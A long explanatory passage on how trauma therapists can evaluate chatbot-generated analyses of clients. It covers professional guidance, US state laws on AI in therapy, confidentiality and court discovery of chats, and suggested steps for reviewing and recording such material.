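The health advisory excludes technology that clinicians use to aid their own practice. ChatGPT is a consumer product, but a therapist who pastes in session notes is using it professionally, and so would have to turn to the 2025 ethical guidance instead. According to Cooper and colleagues, that guidance states that a tool's sophistication does not reduce the need for human oversight.

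The American Psychological Association has also published a *Companion Checklist* (2026) for choosing a product. It asks whether the company trains its AI on user data, how long and where it stores the data, and whether it provides a sample consent form. According to Golden and Aboujaoude, it also asks about clinical evidence and clinicians' involvement. These questions are useful before buying a product, but a product that passes on every point could still give a wrong account of someone's childhood.

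The Utah letter gives some of the clearest guidance on checking individual replies. It says therapists should review all AI-generated text about a patient before they put it in the record, share it with another provider, or use it to decide on a diagnosis or treatment, and should label it as AI-generated. One reason for the label is that a lawyer or clinician who later reads an odd sentence in the record will know that the AI may have made it up.

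The letter's best-known phrase, "reasonable doubt", appears in the heading of a short passage that asks therapists to evaluate AI-suggested diagnoses and treatments critically and to treat AI as a supplement to their own judgement. Lawyers use the phrase for a standard of proof, but the letter sets no such standard. If a chatbot suggested that a client had the dissociative subtype of PTSD, a therapist following the letter would know to doubt the suggestion, but not how much evidence would resolve that doubt.

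A less noticed and much stricter requirement is that therapists should know how often, and in what circumstances, a tool produces inaccurate output. Studies such as the one by Kaliosis and colleagues give at least a rough idea of this for estimating PTSD symptom scores from a transcript. But nobody has measured the error rate for explaining why a particular client freezes, so no therapist can meet the requirement for that use. Taken literally, it would rule out using a chatbot for such explanations, although that conclusion isn't in the letter.

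The New Zealand board compares AI tools with psychological tests. A psychologist needn't understand the programming, but must know enough about a tool's purpose, accuracy, privacy and bias to judge whether it suits the situation. Psychologists should use only tools whose makers publish enough information to make that judgment. They already know how to ask such questions about a questionnaire, but many clinicians may need help applying them to a chatbot. In the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), 80% of members were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI.

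The comparison has limits, because a questionnaire's questions are the same for everyone and a chatbot may change them. Golden and Aboujaoude give the example of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that researchers tested with fixed wording and order. If a chatbot paraphrases the questions or works them into a conversation, they argue, clinicians can't assume that the score means the same thing. The same reasoning applies to the PCL-5, so a client who reports that ChatGPT "gave her the PCL and she got 52" should fill in the standard version.

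Clinton and colleagues set a clearer limit by saying that psychologists should use a tool that lacks sufficient evidence only for exploration, support or research, and not as the basis for decisions that may affect someone's well-being. Under this rule, a therapist could still ask ChatGPT for ideas about a case, but could not change a client's treatment based on its reply alone.

The Australian Psychological Society addresses interpretation most directly. Its guidelines rule out AI as a substitute for formulation, clinical judgement or professional decision-making. Gemma Sharp, the lead expert on the guidelines, points out that some AI scribes, which transcribe sessions and write notes, now also suggest next steps for the client. A therapist who bought a note-taking tool may therefore receive chatbot analysis without asking for it. Sharp worries that such suggestions narrow clinicians' thinking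 and make generic advice seem more authoritative than it is. The society also requires that a tool at least not worsen clients' outcomes, and does not accept saving time as a sufficient reason to use it.

The American Psychiatric Association's position is harder to apply. Its statement describes suggesting care plans and identifying possible diagnoses from medical records as opportunities for AI. It also lists automated treatment planning, automated diagnosis from records and chatbots as uses that carry "high or unacceptable risk", without specifying which risks are high and which are unacceptable. The difference between the two lists seems to be whether a clinician makes the final decision. If so, the policy relies on the clinician's review to make a risky use acceptable, and the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that this review will be enough.

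Cooper and colleagues take that evidence most seriously. They want therapists to form their own view first, partly because of the *NEJM AI* trial, and advise analysing AI text critically rather than treating it as a draft to edit lightly. By contrast, Clinton and colleagues warn of automation bias and prescribe human oversight as the remedy. This is close to circular, because automation bias is a failure of the person who oversees the AI.

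Oversight works when the clinician knows the subject well enough to spot errors. Gabriel Cline, a Missouri psychologist, told ASPPB about an AI system that repeatedly produced incorrect test results. He caught the errors because he knew the tests, and said he might otherwise have accepted the results. An expert can recognise the correct result of a test, but can't check a chatbot's theory about a client's father in the same way.

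### When the client has to know

The documents differ most on consent. Suppose a therapist asks ChatGPT for a formulation of the client who freezes when her partner shouts, but leaves out the client's name.

In Australia, the society's guidelines would require the client's written consent beforehand. They require it whenever a tool involves client data, influences clinical decisions or contributes to the record. The consent has to cover the particular tool, so a general line about "AI" on an intake form isn't enough. The therapist must explain what information the tool will use, how the company stores it, who can access it, the privacy risks, and the client's right to withdraw consent.

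The Utah letter calls for consent when AI records or transcribes sessions, or when a client talks to a chatbot as part of treatment. It calls only for disclosure when AI writes text for the record or produces an individual treatment plan. Neither category includes a chatbot's formulation that the therapist reads and considers but does not copy.

The New Zealand board's advice on consent depends on how large a part the AI plays. If it has a substantial role in analysing a client's information, diagnosing her or choosing her treatment, the psychologist should obtain her consent. If it only adds to the psychologist's own reasoning, as a lecture or a talk with a colleague might, disclosure may be unnecessary. The board still suggests that psychologists consider always mentioning AI for now, because many people are unfamiliar with its use in health care.

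The American Psychiatric Association wants patients to know if AI is driving clinical decisions. Clinton and colleagues go further and expect psychologists to disclose any AI use that informs a decision. Cline thinks psychologists should tell clients at intake which tool they plan to use and how, and not use it if the client refuses.

The New Zealand and American psychiatric standards both ask therapists to judge how much a chatbot has influenced them. This is a weakness because clinicians may not notice such influence, as the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues suggests. A therapist could therefore adopt most of ChatGPT's formulation, sincerely regard ChatGPT as a minor aid and tell the client nothing. The Australian rule partly avoids this problem because it depends on whether the therapist entered client data, which is a matter of fact.

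Stricter consent has its own problems. Sharp reports that clients are almost too willing to agree, so they may sign more because they trust the therapist than because they understand the tool. The New Zealand board warns that a long list of risks can hide the ones that matter. It suggests telling clients what is relevant to them, possibly including how much experience the psychologist has with AI. It cites a 2009 case in which the country's health commissioner found that a surgeon should have told a patient about his limited experience with robot-assisted surgery.

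The documents also differ on what happens when a client refuses the use of AI. The New Zealand board says she should not be disadvantaged. In Utah, a therapist who uses AI to write notes or treatment plans can either offer to work without it or make a reasonable effort to refer her to someone who will. A trauma client who changes therapists may have to tell her story again from the beginning, so she may agree to AI use she doesn't want.

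### Who answers for an error

*Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, a 2026 paper, finds that official guidance increasingly agrees on human accountability. The details vary. The Australian Psychological Society holds psychologists solely responsible for all outcomes. Clinton and colleagues say psychologists share accountability with others involved, such as developers and institutions. The American Psychiatric Association wants developers to be liable for injuries caused by their failure to build in established standards of care. Siegel told ASPPB that some states place the responsibility on mental health professionals and hold the platforms harmless.

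Making therapists responsible gives them a motive to look for errors and gives a harmed client someone to complain about, but it doesn't give therapists a better way to tell whether a chatbot's interpretation is true.

### Counsellors, social workers and trauma specialists

Other professions have guidance too. The Utah letter cites an addendum on AI that the American Mental Health Counselors Association added to its ethics code in 2023, and technology standards that four US social work organisations issued in 2017, when mental health chatbots still followed scripts.

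General ethics codes offer some guidance. *Ethical Decision-Making Guidelines for Mental Health Clinicians* applies the American Counseling Association's 2014 code and the National Association of Social Workers' 2021 code to AI. Both codes require consent in language the client understands, and treat it as a continuing process that covers the techniques, risks and benefits of treatment. A therapist could reasonably conclude that asking ChatGPT for a treatment plan is a technique the client should know about, although neither code was written with that in mind.

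*The big issue*, a magazine article from Britain's BACP, reports that 66.4% of the association's members are concerned about the accuracy of AI's recommendations. The article describes members' opinions and is not professional guidance.

The International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies (ISTSS), a leading organisation in the trauma field, does not appear to have issued a statement on chatbots, although trauma specialists have discussed AI at length. *Generative artificial intelligence in posttraumatic stress disorder treatment* (2025), in the *Journal of Traumatic Stress*, presents five emerging uses of clinical AI tools in PTSD treatment. Some came from a symposium at the ISTSS annual meeting, which does not make them official positions of the society.

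Cooper and colleagues predict that AI will struggle with ethical dilemmas, complex trauma and crises. They offer no data on complex trauma, and their prediction concerns AI's ability to provide care, so it doesn't help a therapist decide whether to trust a chatbot's reading of a client's dissociation.

### The documents compared

In the table, a dash means that a document's main recommendations, or its published summary, do not address the subject.

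| Document | Output the client brings | Material the clinician enters | General-purpose chatbots | Checking the output | Trauma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Psychiatric Association, position statement, March 2024 | – | Warns about automated diagnosis and treatment planning | Lists chatbots as a high or unacceptable risk | Warns about invented citations | – |
| Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, letter, April 2025 | Only if the therapist recommended the chatbot | Yes | Not treated separately | Review before recording, sharing or deciding | – |
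| *Ethical guidance*, American Psychological Association, June 2025 | – | Yes | – | Human oversight | – |
| New Zealand Psychologists Board, guidelines, September 2025 | – | Yes | ChatGPT only as an example | Always review | – |
| American Psychological Association, health advisory, November 2025 | Yes | Excluded | Yes | Review guidance regularly with the client | – |
| Clinton and colleagues, principles, May 2026 | – | Yes | – | Oversight, and evidence before decisions | – |
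| American Psychological Association, public guide, June 2026 | Yes, as advice to users | – | Yes | Ask a health care practitioner | – |
| Cooper and colleagues, Division 29 report, September 2026 | Warn clients of the pitfalls | Yes | Yes, as a safety and privacy risk | Reason first, then verify | One remark on complex trauma |
| Australian Psychological Society, guidelines | Only clients' own recordings of sessions | Yes, with written consent for each tool | Warns about tools trained on unverified data | Verify output and references | – |

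The Australian entry on recordings concerns clients who want to record or transcribe sessions with their own technology. The society says it is generally better not to agree, partly because the client's app may not meet the standards of the psychologist's system. It recommends discussing the request carefully and explaining any refusal. A client doesn't need anyone's agreement to type what she remembers of the session into ChatGPT afterward, and her summary may be less accurate than a recording.

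### Questions left to the therapist

The recommendations above leave several practical questions open, including how to review a claim that nobody can check, such as the claim that a client has blocked out something her father did. They also include no step for finding out whether the client or the chatbot first mentioned a remembered detail, which is important given the research on suggestion.

Reviewing chat logs also takes time. If a client brings three months of conversations, the therapist has to choose between reading them, sampling them and using the session for treatment. The health advisory calls for regular reviews but doesn't specify how much to review, and the Utah letter's advice about whole chat logs applies only to chatbots the therapist recommended.

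The therapist also has to decide what to keep. The Australian guidelines make AI-generated transcripts and notes part of the clinical record, but a printout from the client's own ChatGPT account is a different kind of document. Keeping it would preserve evidence of what the chatbot suggested and when, but it would also put unverified claims about the client's parents or partner into her file, where another clinician might later read them as her history.

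## What do law and confidentiality require?

A therapist who records ChatGPT's theory about a client's father in the client's file may have to explain it to a licensing board, and a lawyer may ask to see the chat that produced it. In the United States, state law governs most of what therapists may do with AI, and federal privacy law limits what they may paste into it. The state laws on AI in therapy date from 2025 and 2026, and courts have hardly begun to interpret them.

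### What Illinois allows

The best-known of these laws is the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 1 August 2025. The Act restricts therapists less than the state regulator's announcement suggests. That announcement, IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), describes a ban on AI in therapeutic decision-making.

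They may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing. They may also use it for "supplementary support", which includes preparing therapy notes and analysing anonymised data to track a client's progress. In both cases they keep "full responsibility" for whatever the tool produces. They may not let AI:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication
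- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without the therapist's review and approval
- detect emotions or mental states.

The Act requires consent only if someone records or transcribes the session. The therapist must then tell the client in writing that they will use AI and for what purpose, and the client must agree in writing. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. A therapist who types up a session from memory and pastes it into a chatbot needs no consent under the Act, although some professional bodies would expect it.

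The regulator can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending partly on the harm done. The definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so the four bans do not seem to apply to psychiatrists. Read literally, it would also stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy at all, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended.

### The Illinois Act and the three routes

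The Act regulates people and companies that provide therapy, so a client may ask ChatGPT whatever she likes. A therapist who reads the reply she brings in is probably not "using" AI. This is less clear if the therapist encourages her to continue. Therapeutic communication includes reassurance and empathy, but only in "a clinical or professional setting". A chat at home might count as part of such a setting if her therapist has assigned it as homework.

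When the therapist enters the case material, whether the chatbot's analysis is legal may depend on what the therapist asks. If the therapist describes the client who froze by the sink and asks for a treatment plan, the Act permits this as long as the therapist reviews and approves the plan. But if the therapist asks whether the client was dissociating, the chatbot may be detecting a mental state. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026), a comparison of state laws, points out that the ban on detecting mental states has no exception for output that a therapist has reviewed.

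The Illinois General Assembly did not define "detect" or "mental states". The ban could cover only software that analyses faces and voices, or it could cover any chatbot that infers what a client felt, and therefore most formulations. Under the broader reading, Illinois could forbid the question about dissociation while permitting a treatment plan that depends on the answer.

"Review and approval" has no definition either. A therapist who skims a plan, misses an error and accepts it has arguably complied.

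The Act appears to ban an agreed tool for use between sessions if it comforts the client or helps her reflect on her feelings as part of her treatment, even if the therapist reads every exchange. It would probably allow a form that only records her sleep and mood.

### Stricter and looser states

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits therapists from using AI in connection with care they provide directly to a patient. They may use it for administrative tasks but must independently check the accuracy of any billing material or session notes it produces. Unlike Illinois's law, Nevada's covers psychiatrists. Its penalty of up to $15,000 applies to AI companies and unlicensed people, while therapists face professional discipline.

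*AI regulation in Nevada*, a guide from the state's social work association, NASW Nevada, lists "research or idea generation" among the permitted uses. The statute's examples don't include this, although the list is open-ended. A therapist who relied on the guide to ask ChatGPT for ideas about a particular client would be taking a risk, because that looks like clinical work.

Several more states passed laws in 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) applies from August. It lets AI draft treatment plans if the therapist reviews and approves them, and it does not ban AI from detecting emotions. AI may take part in therapeutic communication only while the therapist is also taking part, and the statute specifies that reviewing the interaction afterwards does not meet this requirement.

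The rule has a large exception for tools used for journaling, homework, reflection or session preparation. Therapists may recommend these tools if they don't diagnose or treat mental disorders and clearly state that they are no substitute for clinical care. ChatGPT might qualify when it helps a client plan what to discuss in her next session, but not when it tells her she has the dissociative subtype of PTSD.

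The Vermont General Assembly's *No. 156* (2026) allows professionals to use AI tools if the tools comply with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and the professionals review and approve the resulting services. Rhode Island's wording is stricter. With limited exceptions, therapists there may not use AI to "determine" treatment plans, according to National Law Review.

Utah instead regulates the product, permitting mental health chatbots that disclose that they are AI. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Code* (2025) generally prohibits their suppliers from selling or sharing what users type. According to National Law Review, the definition covers a chatbot that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. Many people believe this about ChatGPT, but a court would have to decide whether that belief is reasonable.

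California nearly enacted a law like Colorado's. Senate Bill 903 would have required a professional to approve AI-generated diagnoses, treatment plans and readings of emotion. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records final votes of 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026, objecting that it would limit clinicians' use of legitimate tools, partly by requiring direct approval of routine screening results. The bill's author plans to reintroduce it.

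California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1979, which takes effect in January 2027. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) explains that health facilities, clinics and physicians will have to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent judgement when AI informs care. This duty may not cover a psychologist in solo practice.

| State | Therapist asks AI for a treatment plan | AI talks with the client between sessions |
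|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Allowed with review and approval, but AI may not detect mental states | Banned if it is therapeutic communication |
| Nevada | Probably banned | Banned as part of care |
| Colorado | Allowed with review and approval | Banned as therapy unless the therapist takes part live; some wellness tools exempt |
| Vermont | Allowed with a HIPAA-compliant tool, review and approval | Same conditions, but unclear whether later review is enough |
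| California, from January 2027 | Allowed if a licensed provider exercises independent judgement | AI may not perform a licensed professional's functions independently |

No federal statute overrides these laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement as the past year's main attempts to override state AI laws. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court.

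The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in the House of Representatives, covers only developers of very large models and would preserve state rules for those who use AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the bill's Democratic sponsor is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Neither version seems likely to free therapists from state licensing rules.

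### Two countries outside the United States

In Germany, a psychotherapist who reveals a client's secret without authority commits a crime under section 203 of the Criminal Code, punishable by up to a year in prison or a fine. Therapists may share secrets with a service provider as far as the service requires, but they must bind the provider to secrecy. An ordinary consumer chatbot account does not bind the provider in this way.

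The European Union's data protection regulation also gives health data special protection, and a history without the client's name is still personal data if someone could reasonably identify her. The EU's AI Act bans some software that infers emotions, but only in workplaces and education, and with an exception for medical uses, so its ban is much narrower than the Illinois ban.

Australia's Privacy Act covers even therapists who work alone, because its small-business exemption doesn't extend to health services. A therapist who discloses a client's details to a company abroad must usually take reasonable steps to ensure the company handles them properly, and can be liable if it doesn't.

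### What happens to trauma material in a consumer chatbot

The company that runs a chatbot receives everything the client types. As Judge Jed Rakoff noted in *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Anthropic's privacy policy of February 2025 allowed it to collect users' messages and Claude's replies, train on them, and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. In autumn 2025, Anthropic began asking consumer users whether it could train on their chats, with a retention period of five years for those who agreed and 30 days for those who refused. OpenAI also lets users opt out of training, but opting out doesn't stop either company from receiving and storing the conversation.

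A lawsuit between other people can also affect how long a company keeps a chat. In 2025, a court hearing a copyright case against OpenAI ordered it to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including those users had deleted. The Nation (2025) warned that this exposed survivors of sexual assault who had confided in ChatGPT because they had no other support. The court ended the general preservation requirement that autumn, but in January 2026 a judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

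HIPAA covers most US therapists, including those who bill insurers electronically, but not what a client tells ChatGPT on her own account. Before a covered therapist gives identifiable client information to an AI company to process, the company must sign a business associate agreement, a contract that limits its use of the information and requires it to protect the data and report breaches. AI companies offer these agreements for some business products but not for ordinary consumer accounts. A covered therapist who pastes identifiable session notes into a personal ChatGPT account therefore violates HIPAA, even if she has turned off the use of her chats for training.

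Taking the notes outside HIPAA requires more than removing the client's name. Under the simpler of HIPAA's two de-identification methods, the therapist must remove 18 kinds of identifier for the client and her relatives and employers, including exact dates and most places smaller than a state. The therapist must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the client. Under the other method, a qualified expert must determine that the risk of identification is very small.

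Trauma histories are hard to anonymise because the events may be distinctive. Suppose a client survived a hotel fire, lost her sister in it and later testified against the owner. Her story may fit only one person, and someone could find her name in a newspaper archive. The therapist could change the fire to a flood and the sister to a friend, but the chatbot would then be analysing a different loss. The same problem affects the Illinois provision on "anonymized data", a term the Act doesn't define.

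### Can a court see the chats?

US courts generally can't force a client or her therapist to reveal what she said in confidence during treatment. The Supreme Court recognised this privilege for federal cases in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), and every state has its own version with its own exceptions. No court appears to have extended the privilege to a conversation with a general-purpose chatbot.

The closest ruling concerns attorney-client privilege, which is similar to the privilege for therapy. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with defrauding investors, had used Claude before his arrest to prepare reports on his possible defence, which he later gave to his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Judge Rakoff held that no privilege covered them, because Claude isn't a lawyer, its privacy policy gave Heppner no reasonable expectation of confidentiality,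 and his lawyers had not told him to use it.

Much of this reasoning would apply to therapy. Claude isn't a therapist either, and Rakoff wrote that every recognised privilege requires a trusting human relationship. He also suggested the answer might have been different if Heppner had used Claude because his lawyers told him to. A client might make a similar argument about a tool her therapist prescribed, but that argument is untested, and the ruling does not bind other judges.

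Heppner's lawyers said that some of what he typed into Claude had come from them. Rakoff replied in a footnote that even if this information had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude. By the same logic, a client who tells a chatbot what her therapist said could weaken the privilege for that part of the session.

Other courts have been more protective. National Law Review's *Everything’s Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (2026) describes rulings from Michigan, Colorado and Texas that protected material people had prepared with AI for their own lawsuits. The Texas judge read a businessman's ChatGPT conversations in private and ordered the release of only a few pages. The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate* (2026) explains that the Michigan judge also found the demand for the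 plaintiff's AI records late, irrelevant and disproportionate.

These rulings concern the work-product rule, which protects material prepared for litigation. The rule might cover a client's chats about her court case, but it is unlikely to cover a chat in which she asked ChatGPT why she froze. The best protection for that chat may be the ordinary requirement that evidence be relevant and that demands for it be proportionate.

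The danger is greatest for clients whose credibility or state of mind is in dispute. If a client has reported an assault, the defence may seek her chats to look for details that ChatGPT suggested. In a custody case, the other parent's lawyer could quote a late-night message saying she couldn't cope with the children and leave out the calmer messages around it.

In a US asylum case, the decision-maker may count inconsistencies between an applicant's statements against her, even on points that aren't central to her claim. People with PTSD often remember events in a different order or recall new details later. If an applicant has told her story to a chatbot on six nights, the government may have six more versions to compare with her application, provided it can obtain them, for example from her phone.

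Chats can also help a client. A message describing an assault, written months before she considered a lawsuit, may support her account. Deleting it could remove useful evidence, and deleting relevant messages may be unlawful once she expects a court case. She needs a lawyer's advice before deleting anything, and a therapist shouldn't tell her to delete messages.

### A chat log in the clinical record

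Giving the log to a therapist may not protect the original in the client's ChatGPT account from disclosure. Rakoff held that unprivileged documents do not become privileged when someone gives them to a lawyer, and other courts may apply the same rule to therapists.

The therapist, however, may show their copy of the log only to people HIPAA and state confidentiality law allow. In Illinois, all records a licensed professional keeps are confidential except as the state's mental health confidentiality law requires. The client and therapist's discussion of the log in session should be privileged to the same extent as the rest of their conversation.

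Filing the chat log also creates another copy that people can request. The client may authorise the release of her record to an insurer without remembering what is in it, or a court may order its disclosure. HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, which a therapist writes about a session and keeps apart from the main record. A client's printout probably doesn't qualify, because the therapist didn't write it. A short note of what she asked, what the chatbot suggested and how the therapist responded would preserve the clinically important part without keeping three months of chats in the record.

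### Legal liability for a wrong analysis

Most of these laws leave the therapist responsible. Illinois explicitly assigns the therapist "full responsibility", and a therapist in Colorado or Vermont who approves an AI-generated plan has accepted it as their own work. In a malpractice suit, the client would have to show that the therapist fell below the standard of a reasonably competent professional and harmed the client as a result. If a therapist stopped a client's exposure treatment because ChatGPT wrongly called it dangerous, the chatbot's involvement would be a poor defence.

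Under Colorado's statute, the section on how companies present AI to the public does not make therapists liable for defects in a developer's AI. This provision doesn't protect a therapist who carelessly accepts a wrong answer.

Developers may still be liable, but a human reviewer can make them harder to sue. A company can argue that the clinician's failure to catch the chatbot's error was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the link between its product and the harm. Holland & Knight report that California's Assembly Bill 2575 would have barred this argument for AI tools that support clinical decisions. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill for other reasons. Some clients are suing developers directly. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) covers a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment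 for his mental health.

Endorsing a chatbot's analysis can be as legally risky as asking for one. In 1994, a California jury ruled on a lawsuit that Gary Ramona had brought against his daughter Holly's therapists. It found that they had negligently implanted or reinforced false memories that he had abused her. Many states do not allow relatives to sue a therapist in this way. Where they can, a therapist who tells a client that ChatGPT is probably right about her father could face a similar claim of reinforcement, even though the idea didn't come from the therapist.

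The law is least clear about a therapist who reads the printout of the chatbot's analysis and says nothing. The client could argue that she took the silence as agreement, and the therapist could deny relying on the analysis. Without a note from that session, a court would have to decide whose recollection to believe.

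## How should a therapist work with chatbot analysis?

A therapist who asks about chatbot use early in treatment is less likely to be unprepared when a client brings in a printout of a chatbot's analysis. Nobody has tested a complete method for working with such analysis in trauma therapy. Published advice supports some possible steps, and the rest depend on the therapist's judgement.

### Asking about chatbot use

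In *Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how*, a two-page article in *JAMA Psychiatry*, Saba and Weeks (2026) recommend asking about AI as routinely as about sleep, exercise or alcohol. Shaddy Saba, a social work researcher at New York University, suggested a way to ask in comments to the US broadcaster NPR. The therapist mentions that many people now use tools like ChatGPT for emotional support and asks whether the client has. If so, the therapist asks what helped and whether anything was unhelpful or caused problems, then offers to explain the risks. Saba advises against any hint of judgement, because clients who feel judged won't want to work with the therapist.

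The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026) quotes the article's claim that clinicians already have the skills for these conversations. *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, by John Torous, gives some reason to doubt this. Torous directs the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, and his team sent a vignette to more than 100 mental health clinicians. In the version he published, a man in treatment for OCD and anxiety has stopped going to a support group that used to help him. He spends several hours a night talking to a chatbot, which he says understands him better than anyone.

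Most clinicians responded with curiosity, but many didn't ask how much he used the chatbot or in what pattern. Torous doesn't report how many replied or what share missed these questions. His group also runs training on the subject, so it has an interest in finding a gap. Even so, "be curious" is thin advice for a therapist with ten minutes, and his group's list of what to ask about is more useful:

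- how often, for how long and at what times the client uses the chatbot
- what they talk about, and whether they keep returning to the same topics
- what the client gets from it and how it feels afterwards
- whether it is replacing something that used to help
- which chatbot it is, and whether the client would share a transcript.

*The AWARE (AI Use, Why, Attachment, Reality and Risk, and Effect on Functioning) Framework* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) suggests 28 questions, far too many for one session. Two matter especially in trauma work: whether conversations with AI have changed how the client thinks about herself, and whether AI has played a part in decisions about her treatment. Hudon and colleagues also suggest asking about suicidal thoughts she may have discussed with a chatbot. They stress that a therapist who learns of such thoughts must carry out a normal risk assessment,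 which their questions can't replace.

Saba's opening question could miss chatbot analysis, because a client who asked ChatGPT why she can't remember being seven may not think of that as emotional support. In *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy*, Brenner, Gutwald and colleagues (2026) propose a broader intake question that also mentions information, journaling and decisions, and they would tell clients that answering is voluntary. A therapist could also ask, "Has it ever explained your symptoms or your past to you?" and ask again before work on traumatic memories begins, though both suggestions rest on judgement.

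### When the client brings an analysis

Suppose the client who freezes when Dan shouts brings in the chatbot's five-sentence explanation. The therapist could work through it in six steps.

1. Ask what prompted her question and what the answer did for her. This combines Torous's question about what the client gets from a chatbot with one from Hudon and colleagues about why she turns to it. The reply may have calmed her, or it may have persuaded her to cancel her exposure treatment. The therapist should also ask whether she plans to act on it before the next session, and whether she is safe with Dan. Putting those two questions ahead of any discussion of her childhood is a matter of judgement.

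2. See her prompts as well as the answer. A shared transcript would show both, but Brenner and colleagues advise therapists to read such material only with permission and never to demand private logs. If she has three months of chats, she could choose the exchange that affected her most and one that bothered her. That selection rule is judgement, and it may miss something important. If she prefers not to show anything, the therapist can ask what she typed and treat her answer as a recollection.

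3. Form an independent view. Cooper and colleagues recommend this, although trials have given it little support so far. Here it could mean reading her journal entry before the chatbot's reply and writing down one sentence about what stands out. A therapist who does this will probably write about the car keys.

4. Treat the analysis as a hypothesis. Brenner and colleagues describe AI-generated material as something for client and therapist to explore together. Setting at least one rival explanation beside it is judgement. In this case the rival is that she freezes because Dan frightens her now. The therapist might say, "That's one possibility. What else could explain it?"

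5. Test it together, claim by claim. Therapists who use cognitive therapy already test beliefs this way, but no study has tried it with chatbot analysis. The claim that she freezes every time Dan shouts is a good place to start. Besides looking for exceptions, she could consider whether she freezes when other people shout. If she keeps a written record, it should be somewhere Dan won't find it.

6. Record the result. Hudon and colleagues point out that "uses ChatGPT" is of little use in a clinical record. Their model note describes how long the patient uses it, for what purpose, and whether it has affected beliefs, treatment decisions or daily life.

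The fifth step needs an exception for the claim that her father did something frightening that she has blocked out. Trying to recover the event would be a poor test, because the attempt could produce a memory even if the event never happened. The therapist can say that neither of them knows whether it happened, and ask her whether she had the idea before the chatbot mentioned it. None of the published frameworks covers this case, so this advice is a judgement informed by the memory experiments.

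The model note from Hudon and colleagues also leaves out what the chatbot said. For this client, a fuller note might read: "Client brought ChatGPT's explanation of freezing, which suggested a forgotten event involving her father. She reports no memory of one and had not considered the possibility before. We agreed that we don't know whether it happened. Treatment plan unchanged." If she describes such a memory six months later, the therapist will have a record of what she said before it appeared.

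### When the therapist enters the material

Most therapists have had little preparation for using a chatbot themselves. In *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals*, 81.1% of the 766 respondents had received no professional training in AI in the previous 12 months.

The therapist first has to decide what to ask. A general question such as "What can cause people to freeze during arguments?" needs no details about a client, and the therapist can compare the answer with a textbook. Asking "Why does my client freeze?" requires sharing her history and encourages the chatbot to guess. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* (Refoua, Gigi and colleagues, 2026) tells clinicians never to enter identifiable material into insecure commercial systems, which the general question avoids. The general question also seems preferable on clinical grounds,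 though this is a judgement.

Before entering case material, a therapist who has met the duties of consent and privacy should write their own formulation and keep it out of the prompt, since models tend to echo a clinician's opinion. They could then ask the chatbot for several competing explanations and for what would count against each one. No trial has tested that wording, but it may at least stop the therapist from treating the first fluent answer as the only one.

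*Psychotherapists' Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy* (Kuang, Pope and Zhang, 2026) explains why careful prompting isn't enough. Therapists may feel in charge because they wrote the prompt and edited the result, even while the model's output confirms what they already believed. A therapist who rewrites a prompt four times until the formulation "sounds right" has mostly selected for agreement with their own view.

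A colleague can help, particularly one who hears about the case before seeing the chatbot's reply. No trial has tested withholding the reply at first, so this suggestion rests on judgement. Brenner and colleagues recommend that therapists explain any significant AI use to the client, including its limits and the alternatives. They also recommend checking samples of a tool's output and reassessing the tool after a major change. They advise therapists against using a tool they can't assess safely.

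### Agreeing on use between sessions

*How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a guide from the publisher of *The Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*, recommends chatbots only as an addition to care, for low-risk tasks such as monitoring symptoms and practising skills. It advises against relying on an unmonitored chatbot in a crisis. Brenner and colleagues add that therapist and client should agree in advance on what improvement would look like, when to review the arrangement and what would end it.

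The client who was in a car crash might use the chatbot to plan her practice drives and log her distress after each one. She wouldn't use it while listening to recordings of her account, or ask it for accident statistics or interpretations of her memories. She would also have the name of a person or service to contact in an emergency. These particular limits are a judgement based on how exposure works. Some US states may prohibit even this arrangement if the chatbot's replies amount to therapy.

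At the next session, the client could bring the log, one exchange that helped, one that didn't, and anything she now believes or has decided because of a chat. Asking for both kinds of exchange follows Saba and Weeks. A therapist who sees only helpful exchanges will get too favorable a view of the chatbot.

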